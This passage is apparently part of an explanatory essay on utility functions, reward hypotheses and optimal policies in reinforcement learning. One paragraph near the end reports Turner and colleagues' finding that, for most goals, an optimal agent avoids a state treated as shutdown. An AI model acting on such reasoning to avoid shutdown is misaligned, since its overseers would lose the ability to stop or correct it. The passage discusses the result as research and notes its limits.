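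Heylighen concludes that nobody can write down a complete utility function for realistic decisions. Even with only 24 criteria for buying a product, we would have to put a number on its elegance, decide whether sustainability matters one and a half or three times as much as safety, and check whether the criteria can be added up at all. The variables also interact, so there are soon more combinations to evaluate than any computer could handle.

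These are good reasons to doubt that people or animals compute such a function, or that engineers could specify one. But a scalar utility function can still represent the goal of keeping several variables within limits, even though there is no single quantity to increase. We can assign utility 1 to every outcome in which all the variables stay within their limits and 0 to every other outcome. The expected utility of a plan is then the probability that the agent stays within all the limits, and an agent that chooses the plan with the highest probability satisfies all four axioms.

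The situation changes if the agent limits an average or a probability instead of the outcome itself. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, give the example of gathering food while keeping risk within a "survival budget". Suppose a rabbit can feed in an open field, where it gets 10 units of food on average but has a 10% risk of being eaten, or at the edge of its burrow, where it gets 2 units at no risk. It wants as much food as possible with a risk of no more than 5%.

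The field exceeds the budget, so the rabbit prefers the burrow. But it does better by tossing a coin to choose between them, which gives it 6 units on average at a risk of exactly 5%. An expected utility maximiser never strictly prefers a lottery to every one of its possible outcomes, because an average cannot exceed the highest number in it. The rabbit also violates independence, because it prefers the burrow to the field but prefers an even chance of field or burrow to an even chance of burrow or burrow.

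The rabbit has the same kind of problem as the flat-hunter who averages first. If the coin lands on "field", the risk is 10% again, and under its own rule the rabbit should stay at home. An animal that cares about dying, and not about the probability it calculated beforehand, has no obvious reason to use such a budget.

Hamidi and Deacon also argue that completeness fails for the overall goal of living things, which is to persist and replicate. Evolution produces grass as well as grasshoppers, and there is no scale on which one is better than the other. This is a good argument against treating evolution as the pursuit of a single objective. It has little bearing on an individual grasshopper, which does not have to rank itself against grass to rank its own options.

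### The homeostatic drive function

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combine many bodily variables into one number. Each variable hᵢ has an ideal value hᵢ*, its setpoint. The animal's drive is its distance from all the setpoints together:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m determine how deviations combine. With n = m = 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance, as *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. The reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

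r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an animal is 3 units too cold and 4 units short of glucose, on suitably chosen scales. With n = m = 2, its drive is √(9 + 16) = 5. A meal that restores its glucose completely leaves a drive of 3, so the meal has a reward of 2. Warming up completely would leave a drive of 4, for a reward of 1. The animal should therefore eat first. If the animal were not cold, the same meal would have a reward of 4. An unrelated need makes food less rewarding, which is one of the patterns that Keramati and Gutkin want the model to reproduce.

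They also want food to be more rewarding to a hungrier animal, which requires n to be greater than m. If an animal has only a glucose deficit and n = m = 2, one unit of glucose has a reward of 1 however hungry the animal is. If n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the deficit, so one unit has a reward of 16 − 9 = 7 for an animal 4 units short, but only 4 − 1 = 3 for an animal 2 units short.

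Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising these rewards over time is equivalent to minimising deviations from the setpoints, provided the animal discounts the future. Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An animal that goes straight from a drive of 5 to 0 earns 5 in total, and so does one that lets its drive rise to 20, which might kill it, before reducing it to 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route still earns 5, but the detour earns −15 + 0.9 × 20 = 3.

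The drive function replaces Ashby's limits with distances from setpoints, so it can give the same value for a state within the limits and a state outside them. Suppose the animal dies if either temperature or glucose is more than 4.5 units from its setpoint. With n = m = 2, being 3 units too cold and 4 short of glucose gives a drive of 5, and so does being 5 units too cold with perfect glucose, but only the second state is fatal. Larger exponents help because they give more weight to the largest deviation. With n = m = 10, the drives are about 4.02 and 5. But someone then has to choose exponents that distinguish survivable states from fatal ones, as the limits did.

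### Preferences that go round in circles

All the goals so far involve a ranking, even if it has gaps. We can also describe what an agent wants by the direction in which it would like things to change. *Using vector fields to visualise preferences and make them consistent* (MichaelA and JustinShovelain, 2020) represents an agent's preferences with an arrow at every possible state. If the states are combinations of wealth and security, each arrow points towards the mix of extra wealth and security the agent would most like from there, and a longer arrow means a stronger preference.

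Sometimes the arrows all point uphill on some landscape. The landscape's height is then a utility function, and the arrows are its gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the climb at each point.

The vector field (−y, x) is not the gradient of any utility function. Its arrow points up at (1, 0), left at (0, 1), down at (−1, 0) and right at (0, −1), so an agent that follows the arrows goes round in a circle. If the arrows were the gradient of a utility function U, U would increase all the way round and be higher when the agent returned to its starting point than when it left, which is impossible because U has only one value at each point.

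We can also check this with algebra. If U existed, its slope would be −y in the x direction and x in the y direction. Differentiating the first with respect to y gives −1, and differentiating the second with respect to x gives 1. For any smooth function these two results must be equal, so no smooth U exists. Their difference, here 2, is the curl of the field, which measures how strongly the arrows rotate around a point.

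A field with no curl is the gradient of a utility function if the space of states has no holes. If we divide (−y, x) by x² + y², the curl is 0 everywhere except at the origin, where the field is undefined, but the arrows still lead round in a circle.

MichaelA and JustinShovelain regard curl as an inconsistency and suggest removing it. By a standard theorem, a well-behaved field can be split into a gradient and a part that only circulates, and they would keep the gradient. For example, an agent following the field (−x − y, x − y) spirals towards the origin. This field is the sum of (−x, −y), which is the gradient of −(x² + y²)/2, and the circular field (−y, x). Without the circular part, the agent would head straight for the origin.

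Removing the circular part of an agent's preferences can reverse some of them. Suppose an agent prefers A to B with strength 3, B to C with strength 3, and C to A with strength 1. The utilities that best fit these strengths are each option's net strength divided by three, the number of options. A gets (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3, B gets 0 and C gets −2/3. The resulting agent is consistent but prefers A to C, the reverse of the original preference.

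Linda Linsefors objected that there is nothing wrong with wanting to move in a circle, or more likely a spiral, if the preferences are between states of the world. Linsefors agreed that circular preferences between whole histories would be inconsistent, but doubted that it makes sense to define preferences over histories. The same distinction between states and histories explained why the Ferris wheel ride could be worth its price.

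### Agents as coalitions

Different utility functions may also belong to different parts of an agent. John Wentworth suggested in 2019 that an agent with incomplete preferences can be thought of as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function, which makes a trade only if no member objects. This is the multi-utility representation with one member for each function. If there are finitely many options and the agent's preferences are transitive, such a committee always exists, because the preferences are exactly those shared by some set of complete rankings. But the agent need not have parts that correspond to the members, just as an agent that can be described by a utility function need not compute utilities.

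A committee does not have to give its members a veto. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi asked what happens if the group itself satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Assume that the members also satisfy them, that everyone uses the same probabilities, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

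U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c

If the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer, we can choose non-negative weights. The theorem does not determine their size, because the unit of each member's utility is arbitrary. If we double the numbers in u₁, we must halve w₁ to keep the same group preferences. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) extends this kind of result to members and groups whose preferences may have gaps or be lexicographic, using vectors in place of single numbers.

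The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the assumption that a group's preferences should satisfy independence. Suppose that Ann and Ben both want the last slice of cake and that the group gives them equal weight. The group is indifferent between giving the slice to Ann and giving it to Ben, so independence requires it to be indifferent between either of these and a coin toss. Many people think the toss is better because it is fair. They average each person's outcomes first and then look at whoever comes off worse. A defender of Harsanyi can answer that "getting the cake after a fair toss" is a different outcome from getting the cake without one. That restores the weighted sum but, as usual, makes the theory harder to contradict.

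The assumption of shared probabilities also matters. The AI researcher Andrew Critch studied what happens when one agent acts on behalf of people who disagree about the facts. Suppose Ann thinks there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow and Ben thinks the chance is 20%. The agent will give the cake to Ann if it rains and to Ben if it stays dry. Each of them thinks they have an 80% chance of getting it, so they both prefer this to a coin toss, which would give each a 50% chance.

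Critch proved in 2017 that an agent has to shift its priorities in this way as it learns if no other plan would be better for one member without being worse for another. After each observation, the agent multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member had assigned to the observation. If Ann and Ben start with weights of 0.5 each and it rains, Ann's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and Ben's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so Ann now counts four times as much as Ben.

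If "Ann gets the cake" and "Ben gets the cake" have fixed utilities, giving Ann the cake when it rains and Ben the cake when it is dry cannot be the uniquely best plan. If one utility were higher, the agent would give that person the cake whatever the weather, and if they were equal, it would not care who got it. The plan does fit a utility function that also depends on the weather, such as one that assigns 0.4 to Ann getting the cake and 0.1 to Ben getting it when it rains, and the reverse when it is dry. The agent can therefore be a maximiser in the permissive sense, though anyone who expects the weights to stay the same would see its treatment of Ann and Ben as a change of values.

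Richard Ngo argued in 2025 that weighted sums are a poor way to build larger agents out of smaller ones, because members can gain by misrepresenting what they want. Suppose Ann's utilities for a beach, a city and a farm holiday are 1, 0.6 and 0, and Ben's are 0.3, 1 and 0. With equal weights, the city wins by 1.6 to 1.3. If Ann reports 0 for the city, the beach wins by 1.3 to 1. Ngo suggests treating agents instead as coalitions whose members bargain under rules that give them reason to be honest. His proposal is a research programme more than a theory. It is most plausible for agents whose parts have private information and can act strategically, and less so when a single mechanism has direct access to both scores.

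### When several quantities reduce to one

Without lotteries, several quantities reduce to one utility function whenever the agent ranks all their combinations completely and transitively and there are finitely many of them. If the quantities vary continuously, it is enough to add that tiny changes to two options never reverse a strict preference between them, a condition that lexicographic preferences violate. With lotteries, the agent has to satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms:

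| How the agent compares lotteries | Expected utility? |
|---|---|
| Highest weighted sum of average scores | Yes |
| Highest average of each outcome's lower score | Yes |
| Highest probability of staying within all limits | Yes |
| Better on every average score, otherwise unranked | No, breaks completeness |
| Best first average, with the second to break ties | No, breaks continuity |
| Highest lower average | No, breaks independence |
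| Most food on average within a risk budget | No, breaks independence and continuity |

An agent can have a single scalar utility function however many quantities it cares about. It can combine them in any way, as long as it does so within each outcome and then averages the results. Hamidi and Deacon accept that a fixed drive function turns many drives into one scalar. They also accept that priorities which change with circumstances need not prevent this, because the state can include those circumstances.

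Even when a single function exists, knowing its value at one moment may help us little in predicting what the agent will do next. Two animals can both have a drive of 5, one because it is 3 units too cold and 4 short of glucose, and the other because it is 4 units too cold and 3 short. The first should look for food and the second for warmth. To predict this we need to know both deficits, which are the inputs to the drive function. If the animal can fix only one of them, we also need a rule for weighing cold against hunger, and for an expected utility maximiser that rule is the utility function.

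## Can a single reward signal express every goal?

In Keramati and Gutkin's model, an animal earns a reward for each meal and tries to earn as much as it can over time. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, suggested in 2004 that we can think of pursuing any goal in this way, as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives at each step. This is his reward hypothesis.

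The claim that a single reward signal can express every goal is stronger than the claim that every agent with goals has a utility function, because it requires the utility of a history to be a sum of separate rewards. Researchers usually also assume that the reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action.

*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that Sutton's textbook uses "goal" both for maximising total reward and for ordinary accomplishments such as getting to the refrigerator. The reward hypothesis is trivial if "goal" means maximising total reward, so the interesting question is whether we can translate ordinary goals into rewards.

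### Reward as a goal and as a training signal

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice can use reward to define the task. She can also reward intermediate steps to help Bob learn the task faster.

Badly placed breadcrumbs change the task. In an example from Abel and Ho, someone training for a marathon sets herself the extra goal of beating the previous day's time. If she gets a point each time she does so, she can earn points forever by running slowly one day and faster the next. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues showed how to avoid this. The runner should lose as much for getting slower as she gains for getting faster. In general, the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ should be

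γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ measures progress and γ is the discount factor. When we add up these rewards over a whole history, everything cancels except −Φ at the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

Even a reward that defines the task perfectly may not become the trained agent's goal. Suppose engineers reward a robot for reaching its charger, which stays by the window during training. The robot may learn to go to the window instead, since both goals earn the same reward until someone moves the charger. The theorems below avoid this problem by assuming that the agent does maximise its reward, and cover only whether a suitable reward exists.

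### A goal that no Markov reward expresses

Suppose a robot does one job every morning and one every afternoon, either watering the plants or sweeping the floor. We want it to do one job in the morning and the other in the afternoon, in either order. The two states are morning and afternoon, and the robot's actions do not affect which comes next.

Let M be the discounted number of mornings and N the discounted number of afternoons. If the robot starts in the morning and γ is 0.9, M is about 5.26 and N about 4.74, whatever it does. The values of the two acceptable policies are

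V(water, sweep) = M·r(morning, water) + N·r(afternoon, sweep)
V(sweep, water) = M·r(morning, sweep) + N·r(afternoon, water)

and the values of the two unacceptable ones are

V(water, water) = M·r(morning, water) + N·r(afternoon, water)
V(sweep, sweep) = M·r(morning, sweep) + N·r(afternoon, sweep).

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as the values of the two unacceptable ones, because both sums contain the same four terms. If both acceptable policies had a higher value than both unacceptable ones, their total would be higher too. So no reward on states and actions expresses the goal.

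Abel and colleagues use a task with this structure to prove their main theorem. They consider three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of histories of a fixed length. For each, there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works.

The result holds even if the robot's actions affect the next state. If a policy is not optimal, changing its action in one state can give a policy that is at least as good. Changing one action in either acceptable policy gives an unacceptable one, so both acceptable policies can beat the others only if both are optimal. But then each job is optimal at either time of day, so doing the same job twice is also optimal.

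A single policy is much easier to reward. If it is deterministic and depends only on the current state, we can give the agent +1 for following it and −1 for doing anything else, as *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes. Problems arise when several policies are acceptable but mixtures of them are not. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies can be the optimal set for some Markov reward exactly when we can list permitted actions for each state so that the set consists of all policies that keep to the lists. "Always go in the same direction" fails this test because the lists would have to permit both left and right in every state, which also lets the agent go left in one state and right in another. "Play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" fails too, because if the random mixture is optimal, so is always playing rock.

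These failures also occur in randomly chosen tasks. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every environment, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and sets whose policies differed more from each other were less likely to have one. A computer can efficiently check whether a suitable reward exists and find one if it does. But Alice has to know which environment Bob will face, because a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

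### Adding memory to the state

The robot's goal is easy to reward if the state includes what it did in the morning. There are then three states: morning, afternoon after watering, and afternoon after sweeping. We can give the robot 1 for doing the other job in the afternoon and 0 for everything else. Doing both jobs, in either order, is then worth about 4.74, and doing the same job twice is worth 0.

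A reward machine is a common way to organise such memory. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) defines it as a finite set of memory states, a rule for moving between them, and a rule for the reward at each move. *Rewarding Behaviors* describes an algorithm that converts a process whose reward depends on the past into an equivalent process with a Markov reward.

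The memory doesn't need to record everything. *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) applies the idea to fairness over time. If Ann and Ben regularly share a cake, whether Ann should get the next slice depends on how many each has had, so the memory can store a tally instead of the full sequence. After 20 slices, there are over a million possible sequences but only 21 possible tallies.

If we let the reward depend on the whole history, the hypothesis is true of any agent that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that we can define the reward for each step as the change in the utility of the history so far, so that the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But any behaviour fits some utility function over histories, so the hypothesis is more informative if the reward depends only on the latest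 experience.

### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals satisfy the hypothesis in this stricter form. They treat a goal as a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories. Such a goal has a Markov reward if and only if it satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence, continuity and a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. They also formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

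Write tA for an experience t followed by A. For each t there must be a number γ, from 0 to 1, such that for all A and B

{q tA, (1 − q) B} ∼ {q tB, (1 − q) A}, where q = 1/(1 + γ).

In terms of utility, this means that putting t in front of both A and B multiplies the difference between them by γ. Suppose a day at the beach has utility 10 and a day at a museum has utility 4. A train journey has a reward of −1 and a γ of 0.5. The journey followed by the beach has utility −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4, and the journey followed by the museum has utility −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1. The difference has shrunk from 6 to 3. Here q is 2/3, and the two lotteries in the axiom have the same expected utility:

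2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 4 = 4 and 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 10 = 4.

If γ is 1, q is 1/2, so an agent with an even chance of going to the beach or the museum doesn't mind which outing the train journey delays.

The rewards follow quickly from the axiom. The first four axioms give a utility function u, and we can set the utility of the empty history to 0. If B is the empty history, the fifth axiom becomes

u(tA) = u(t) + γu(A).

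We can therefore use u(t) as the reward for t. Applying the formula to each later step gives the usual discounted sum, except that γ may differ between experiences. The theorem thus covers ordinary discounting (a constant γ below 1), plain totals (a γ of 1), and experiences after which nothing counts (a γ of 0).

Roughly, the fifth axiom requires that what has already happened never changes which future the agent prefers. The robot with two jobs breaks this axiom, because it should prefer sweeping in the afternoon if it watered in the morning, and watering if it swept. Under the axiom, the morning's work can shrink or remove the difference between the two afternoons, but it can't reverse the preference because γ cannot be negative.

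In Abel and colleagues' second counterexample, the only acceptable policy takes a particular action in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reply that two policies with identical outcomes should rank equally. This seems right if a goal is about what happens, so the robot's task is the more serious problem.

The theorem settles the hypothesis only for goals that satisfy its axioms, and people can still disagree about whether all goals must. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a reward function excludes goals with incomparable parts, and that anyone who writes one should be aware of this.

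### Vector rewards

Another way to express the robot's goal is to use more than one reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives the agent a list of rewards and a minimum expected total for each. A policy is acceptable if it meets every minimum.

In Miura's version of the two-state task, sweeping earns (1, −1) and watering earns (0, 0). The minimums are 2 and −8, so the discounted number of sweeps must be between 2 and 8. With γ = 0.9, the four policies come out as follows:

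| Morning, afternoon | Discounted number of sweeps | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|
| Water, water | 0 | No |
| Water, sweep | 4.74 | Yes |
| Sweep, water | 5.26 | Yes |
| Sweep, sweep | 10 | No |

In general, we can represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. A single reward with a minimum corresponds to a flat boundary through this space, with the acceptable policies on one side and the unacceptable ones on the other. Such a boundary exists if and only if no mixture of acceptable policies coincides with a mixture of unacceptable ones. The robot's four policies form the corners of a parallelogram, with the two acceptable policies at opposite corners. The midpoint between the acceptable policies is therefore also the midpoint between the unacceptable ones, so no flat boundary can separate the two pairs.

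Several rewards, each with its own minimum, set several boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable policies. Together they can separate the two groups as long as no unacceptable policy coincides with a mixture of acceptable ones. Miura proves that this is always possible for deterministic policies, unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy visit the same states and take the same actions there equally often. Vector rewards with minimums can therefore express strictly more than a single Markov reward.

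But the limits express the goal less well than a reward with memory, which depends on what the robot does each day. The limits pick out the right policies from the list of four, but they also allow a robot that tosses a coin before every job. Its discounted number of sweeps is 5, which is within the limits, even though it does the same job twice on half of all days. Miura's theorem for deterministic policies doesn't apply to this robot, because its choices are random.

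### Limits on expected cost

In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected totals of others within limits. For example, a self-driving taxi might maximise its earnings while using no more than 5 units of battery per trip on average.

| Option | Fare | Battery used |
|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 0 | 0 |
| Slow road | 4 | 2 |
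| Main road | 7 | 5 |
| Fast road | 10 | 8 |

The taxi prefers the slow road to the fast road, because the fast road exceeds the limit. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the trip is cancelled and the taxi stays idle. Planning to take the slow road then earns 2 and uses 1 unit of battery on average, while planning to take the fast road earns 5 and uses 4. Both plans are within the limit, so the taxi now prefers the fast road. Mixing each option with the same third option, staying idle, has reversed the taxi's preference, which violates independence.

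The taxi also violates continuity. It prefers the main road to the slow road and the slow road to the fast road. A lottery between the main road and the fast road exceeds the limit if there is any chance of the fast road, so it is worse than the slow road. The main road for certain is better than the slow road. No probability therefore makes the taxi indifferent between the lottery and the slow road. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals can break both axioms.

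Subtracting a fixed penalty for each unit of battery used does not fully replace the limit. If the main road is closed, the taxi's best plan within the limit is to toss a coin between the slow and fast roads, which earns 7 and uses 5 units on average. The fast road scores higher than the slow road if the penalty is below 1 and lower if it is above 1. At exactly 1, both roads score 2, so the coin toss is optimal, but so is always taking the fast road, which breaks the limit.

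Memory does not solve this problem, because even a complete record of one trip does not contain the average over all the trips that might have happened. If the limit applied to each trip separately, we could give a very low utility to trips that exceeded it, but here the limit applies to the average.

Penalties for risk can have the same problem. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to receive another 0 or 1. Each policy's score is its average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, which scores 1, but the agent has to remember the first number. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to the fifth axiom and suggest adding memory to the state. That works in this example, but the scoring rule also violates independence.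 An even chance of 0 or 1 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is lower than the score for getting either number for certain.

### Lexicographic decision processes

Lexicographic goals, which use a second quantity only to break ties in the first, violate continuity but satisfy independence. Shakerinava and colleagues (2025) extend Hausner's theorem about such preferences to decisions over time. They assume completeness, transitivity, independence and memorylessness. Memorylessness requires that, after any event, the agent either ranks the possible futures as it would have without the event or is indifferent between all of them.

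They prove that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a list of rewards for each event such that the agent compares total rewards in order of priority. An event e followed by a future F has utility

u(eF) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(F),

where u and r are now lists of numbers, and Γ(e) is a matrix that takes the place of the discount factor. The matrix can carry some of a higher-priority score over into a lower-priority one, but never the reverse.

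When avoiding one unsafe outcome takes priority over everything else, the list has two entries. The first is minus the probability of that outcome, and the second is the expected discounted reward, counting only histories that stay safe. For example, a reward of 10 followed by a 10% chance of disaster has utility (−0.1, 9). The agent would prefer any plan with a 9% chance of disaster to this one, however small its reward.

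These goals are easier to plan for than constrained ones because they satisfy independence. If the agent discounts every entry in the list, there is always a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. A constrained goal may have no such policy. For example, a taxi that has used 3 units of battery to reach a junction has to take the slow road, while one that has used none can take the main road, so the best action at the junction depends on where the trip began.

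Lexicographic rewards do not help the robot with two jobs, because its goal violates memorylessness. Shakerinava and colleagues also acknowledge that goals that allow no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice.

### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the related but different claim that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. Its best argument is that maximising a simple reward can require a wide range of abilities if the environment is rich enough. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to recognise dirty plates, remember where things go and perhaps persuade children to make less mess.

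The theorem of Abel and colleagues does not refute this claim, because some goals may have no Markov reward even if maximising a well-chosen reward would produce every ability we call intelligent. Satinder Singh and Doina Precup worked on both Silver's paper and Abel's.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to the assumption that the reward is a single number. Their strongest argument is that maximising one total can be unsafe, because an agent may accept serious harm in one respect for a large enough gain in another. They therefore favour agents with several explicit objectives. Silver and colleagues had already answered part of this objection, writing that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regarded methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases.

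This answer covers many goals, but not strict priorities or limits on the expected value of some quantity, such as battery use. Vamplew and colleagues are therefore right that a single reward cannot express everything a designer might want. These exceptions matter only if the designer really wants them. Someone who sets a limit on average battery use may, on reflection, only want the reward to include a suitable penalty for each unit of energy used.

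Separate rewards also preserve information that a single total loses. With a penalty of 1 per unit of battery used, the slow and fast roads both score 2. If the penalty doubles, they score 0 and −6, but a taxi that had recorded only the totals could not work this out. Silver and colleagues could reply that the taxi can see its battery gauge and keep its own record. Even with a single reward, then, an agent may need to track many quantities.

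In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) rejects Silver and colleagues' claim altogether. Glukhov finds that the claim overlaps substantially with radical behaviourism and traces it to economists' picture of people as maximisers. But an idea's origins and its resemblance to other ideas are weak evidence about whether it is true.

In 2026, Abel and Ho proposed treating rewards as a notation for goals, and preferences as the meaning of that notation. This separates the question of which preferences a notation can express from the question of how easily an agent can learn and plan with it, which are often treated as one in the dispute. They list constrained and lexicographic goals among the notations that can express more than Markov rewards. The main advantage of Markov rewards is computational, since an agent can work out the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it.

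The choice of notation can matter even when the meaning is nearly the same. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" describe similar goals, but Abel and Ho suggest that the second is easier to plan from, because thinking of one dish to cook is simpler than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid.

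## Do agents in a finite environment end up in the state of highest utility?

An agent with a utility function may not end up in the state of highest utility, even if its environment has finitely many states. At least one state must have the highest utility, because a finite list of numbers always has a largest one, but the agent may be unable to reach that state or stay in it.

Real environments may be finite too. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* cites an estimate that the universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits of information. If we also limit the length of histories, an agent in such a universe has finitely many possible policies, so at least one must be optimal. But an optimal policy need not lead to the state of highest utility.

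### A loop that beats a resting place

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. One leads to room C, where it can stay for ever and receives a utility of 5 at every step. The other leads to room A, where it receives 3. From A it must go to room B, where it receives 9, and from B it must return to A. The agent can reach B, the room with the highest utility, but cannot stay there.

The loop pays 6 per step on average. With a discount factor of γ, the two options are worth

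Loop: 3 + 9γ + 3γ² + 9γ³ + … = (3 + 9γ)/(1 − γ²)
Room C: 5 + 5γ + 5γ² + 5γ³ + … = (5 + 5γ)/(1 − γ²)

The loop is better if 3 + 9γ is greater than 5 + 5γ, that is, if γ is above 0.5. If γ is 0.9, the loop is worth about 58.4 and room C is worth 50, so the agent keeps moving for ever. If γ is 0.4, the loop is worth about 7.9 and room C about 8.3, so this more impatient agent settles in room C, which gives less reward than B.

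If the agent does not discount, both totals are infinite, so it cannot use them to choose a door. Researchers then usually compare average rewards, which are higher for the loop by 6 to 5. But a plan that wastes its first million steps has the same long-run average as one that does not.

### Optimal policies in finite decision processes

Every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. From every starting state, this policy does at least as well as any other, including policies that choose actions at random or base them on earlier states and actions.

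To find such a policy, we can start with any stationary policy and work out what each state is worth under it. If a different action in some state, followed by the old policy, would be worth more, we switch to that action permanently. The new policy is better from that state and no worse from any other. There are only finitely many stationary policies (16 if there are four states with two actions each), so the improvements must come to an end. At that point every state satisfies

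V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)V(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. No single departure from the policy helps, so no finite series of departures does either, and discounting makes the distant future too small to matter.

The theorem guarantees a fixed rule, but an agent following that rule may never settle in one location. For example, the optimal rule for the agent with γ = 0.9 is to enter room A and then keep going round.

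The best rule can change as the agent becomes more patient, but David Blackwell proved that, for any given rewards, it changes only finitely many times as γ approaches 1. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) shows that in an environment with n states and no chance events, the ranking of two routes from the same state can reverse at most 2n − 2 times. With a starting room and rooms A, B and C, the limit is six reversals, but only one occurs, at γ = 0.5.

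A patient agent ends up in the best state it can reach if it can stay put in every state and nothing happens by chance, as in the ring of three rooms, where circling never beat stopping in the best room. How patient it has to be depends on the distance. Suppose its present room gives a reward of 5 per step, and a room that gives 6 lies beyond ten rooms that give nothing. The journey is worthwhile only if 6γ¹⁰ > 5, which requires γ to be above about 0.982. If γ is 0.9, the total discounted reward is about 21 for making the journey and 50 for staying put.

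We can sometimes predict where a very patient agent will go without knowing its rewards. Suppose it can settle in one room on the left or any of ten rooms on the right. If we draw each room's reward independently from the same distribution, each room is equally likely to be the best, so the agent goes right for 10/11 of the possible reward functions. Turner and colleagues treat the single room as shutdown and infer that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most goals. They acknowledge that a different distribution of goals could favour any part of the environment, and that learned policies are rarely optimal.

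### Final states, totals and histories

Where a maximiser ends up also depends on what its utility function measures. Suppose the agent with two doors has exactly 11 steps after choosing a door:

| Route | Final room | Reward in the final room | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | A | 3 | 63 |
| Room C | C | 5 | 55 |

An agent that cares only about the final room chooses C, while one that cares about the total chooses the loop and finishes in A, the worst of the three rooms. With 12 steps, both would choose the loop and finish in B.

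When utility depends on the history, the final room may not matter. An agent that wants to have visited both A and B has what it wants after two steps, wherever it goes next. Hibbard assigns a utility to the history up to each step and adds up the discounted results. Unless we fix the utility function before seeing the history, we learn little by saying that an agent ends up with the best history it can get.

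### Targets and missing maxima

An agent that maximises the probability of meeting a target has a reason to continue even after it appears to have met the target, as long as there is any doubt.

Suppose an agent has to deliver at least 100 working light bulbs. It gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Each bulb has a 1% chance of being faulty, and the agent cannot test them. If it packs 100 bulbs, it has a 37% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% with 101 bulbs, 92% with 102 and 98% with 103, but it never reaches 100%. If bulbs are free, the agent will pack every bulb it can find, even after success is almost certain.

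A small penalty for each extra bulb is enough to stop the agent from adding more. If each bulb after the first hundred lowers utility by 0.01, the agent packs 104, because the 104th raises the chance of success by 0.016 and the 105th by only 0.003. An agent that settles for the first plan with at least a 95% chance of success stops at 103, but it is not maximising that chance.

In a finite environment the bulbs eventually run out, so there is a best plan. If the supply is endless and bulbs are free, there is no best plan, because packing one more bulb would always have been better, yet an agent that packs forever delivers nothing and gets 0. The agent can still come very close to the best imaginable result, since 105 bulbs give it a 99.9% chance of success.

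Discounting can restore a maximum. If each extra bulb takes one step to pack and γ is 0.9, the best plan is to deliver 102 bulbs. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives general conditions for this. An optimal policy exists if rewards are bounded, the discount factors have a finite sum, and the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step. The environment may have infinitely many states.

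### Giving up on the better option

The agents discussed so far knew what each choice would lead to. An agent that has to learn this may rationally stop exploring while some of its beliefs about the outcomes are still wrong.

The classic result, from Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974), is that even a shop with the best possible policy may end up charging the wrong price for ever. The shop does not know how many customers will buy at each price, and it can learn only by trying prices out. A "two-armed bandit" is a slot machine with two levers whose odds the player does not know.

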